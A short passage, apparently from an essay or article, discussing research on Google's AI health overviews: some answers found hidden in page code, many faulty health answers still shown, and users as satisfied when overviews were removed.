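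Hu and colleagues found overviews hidden in the code of Google's pages, and these are closer to the remedy described here. Nobody outside Google knows how it chose which overviews to hide, or how many of the hidden answers were correct.

Whatever rule Google uses to hide answers, it still shows most health answers, including many of the faulty ones that Agnoli and colleagues found. Google could probably hide more of these without annoying users, since people were just as satisfied with Google when Agarwal and Sen removed every overview.
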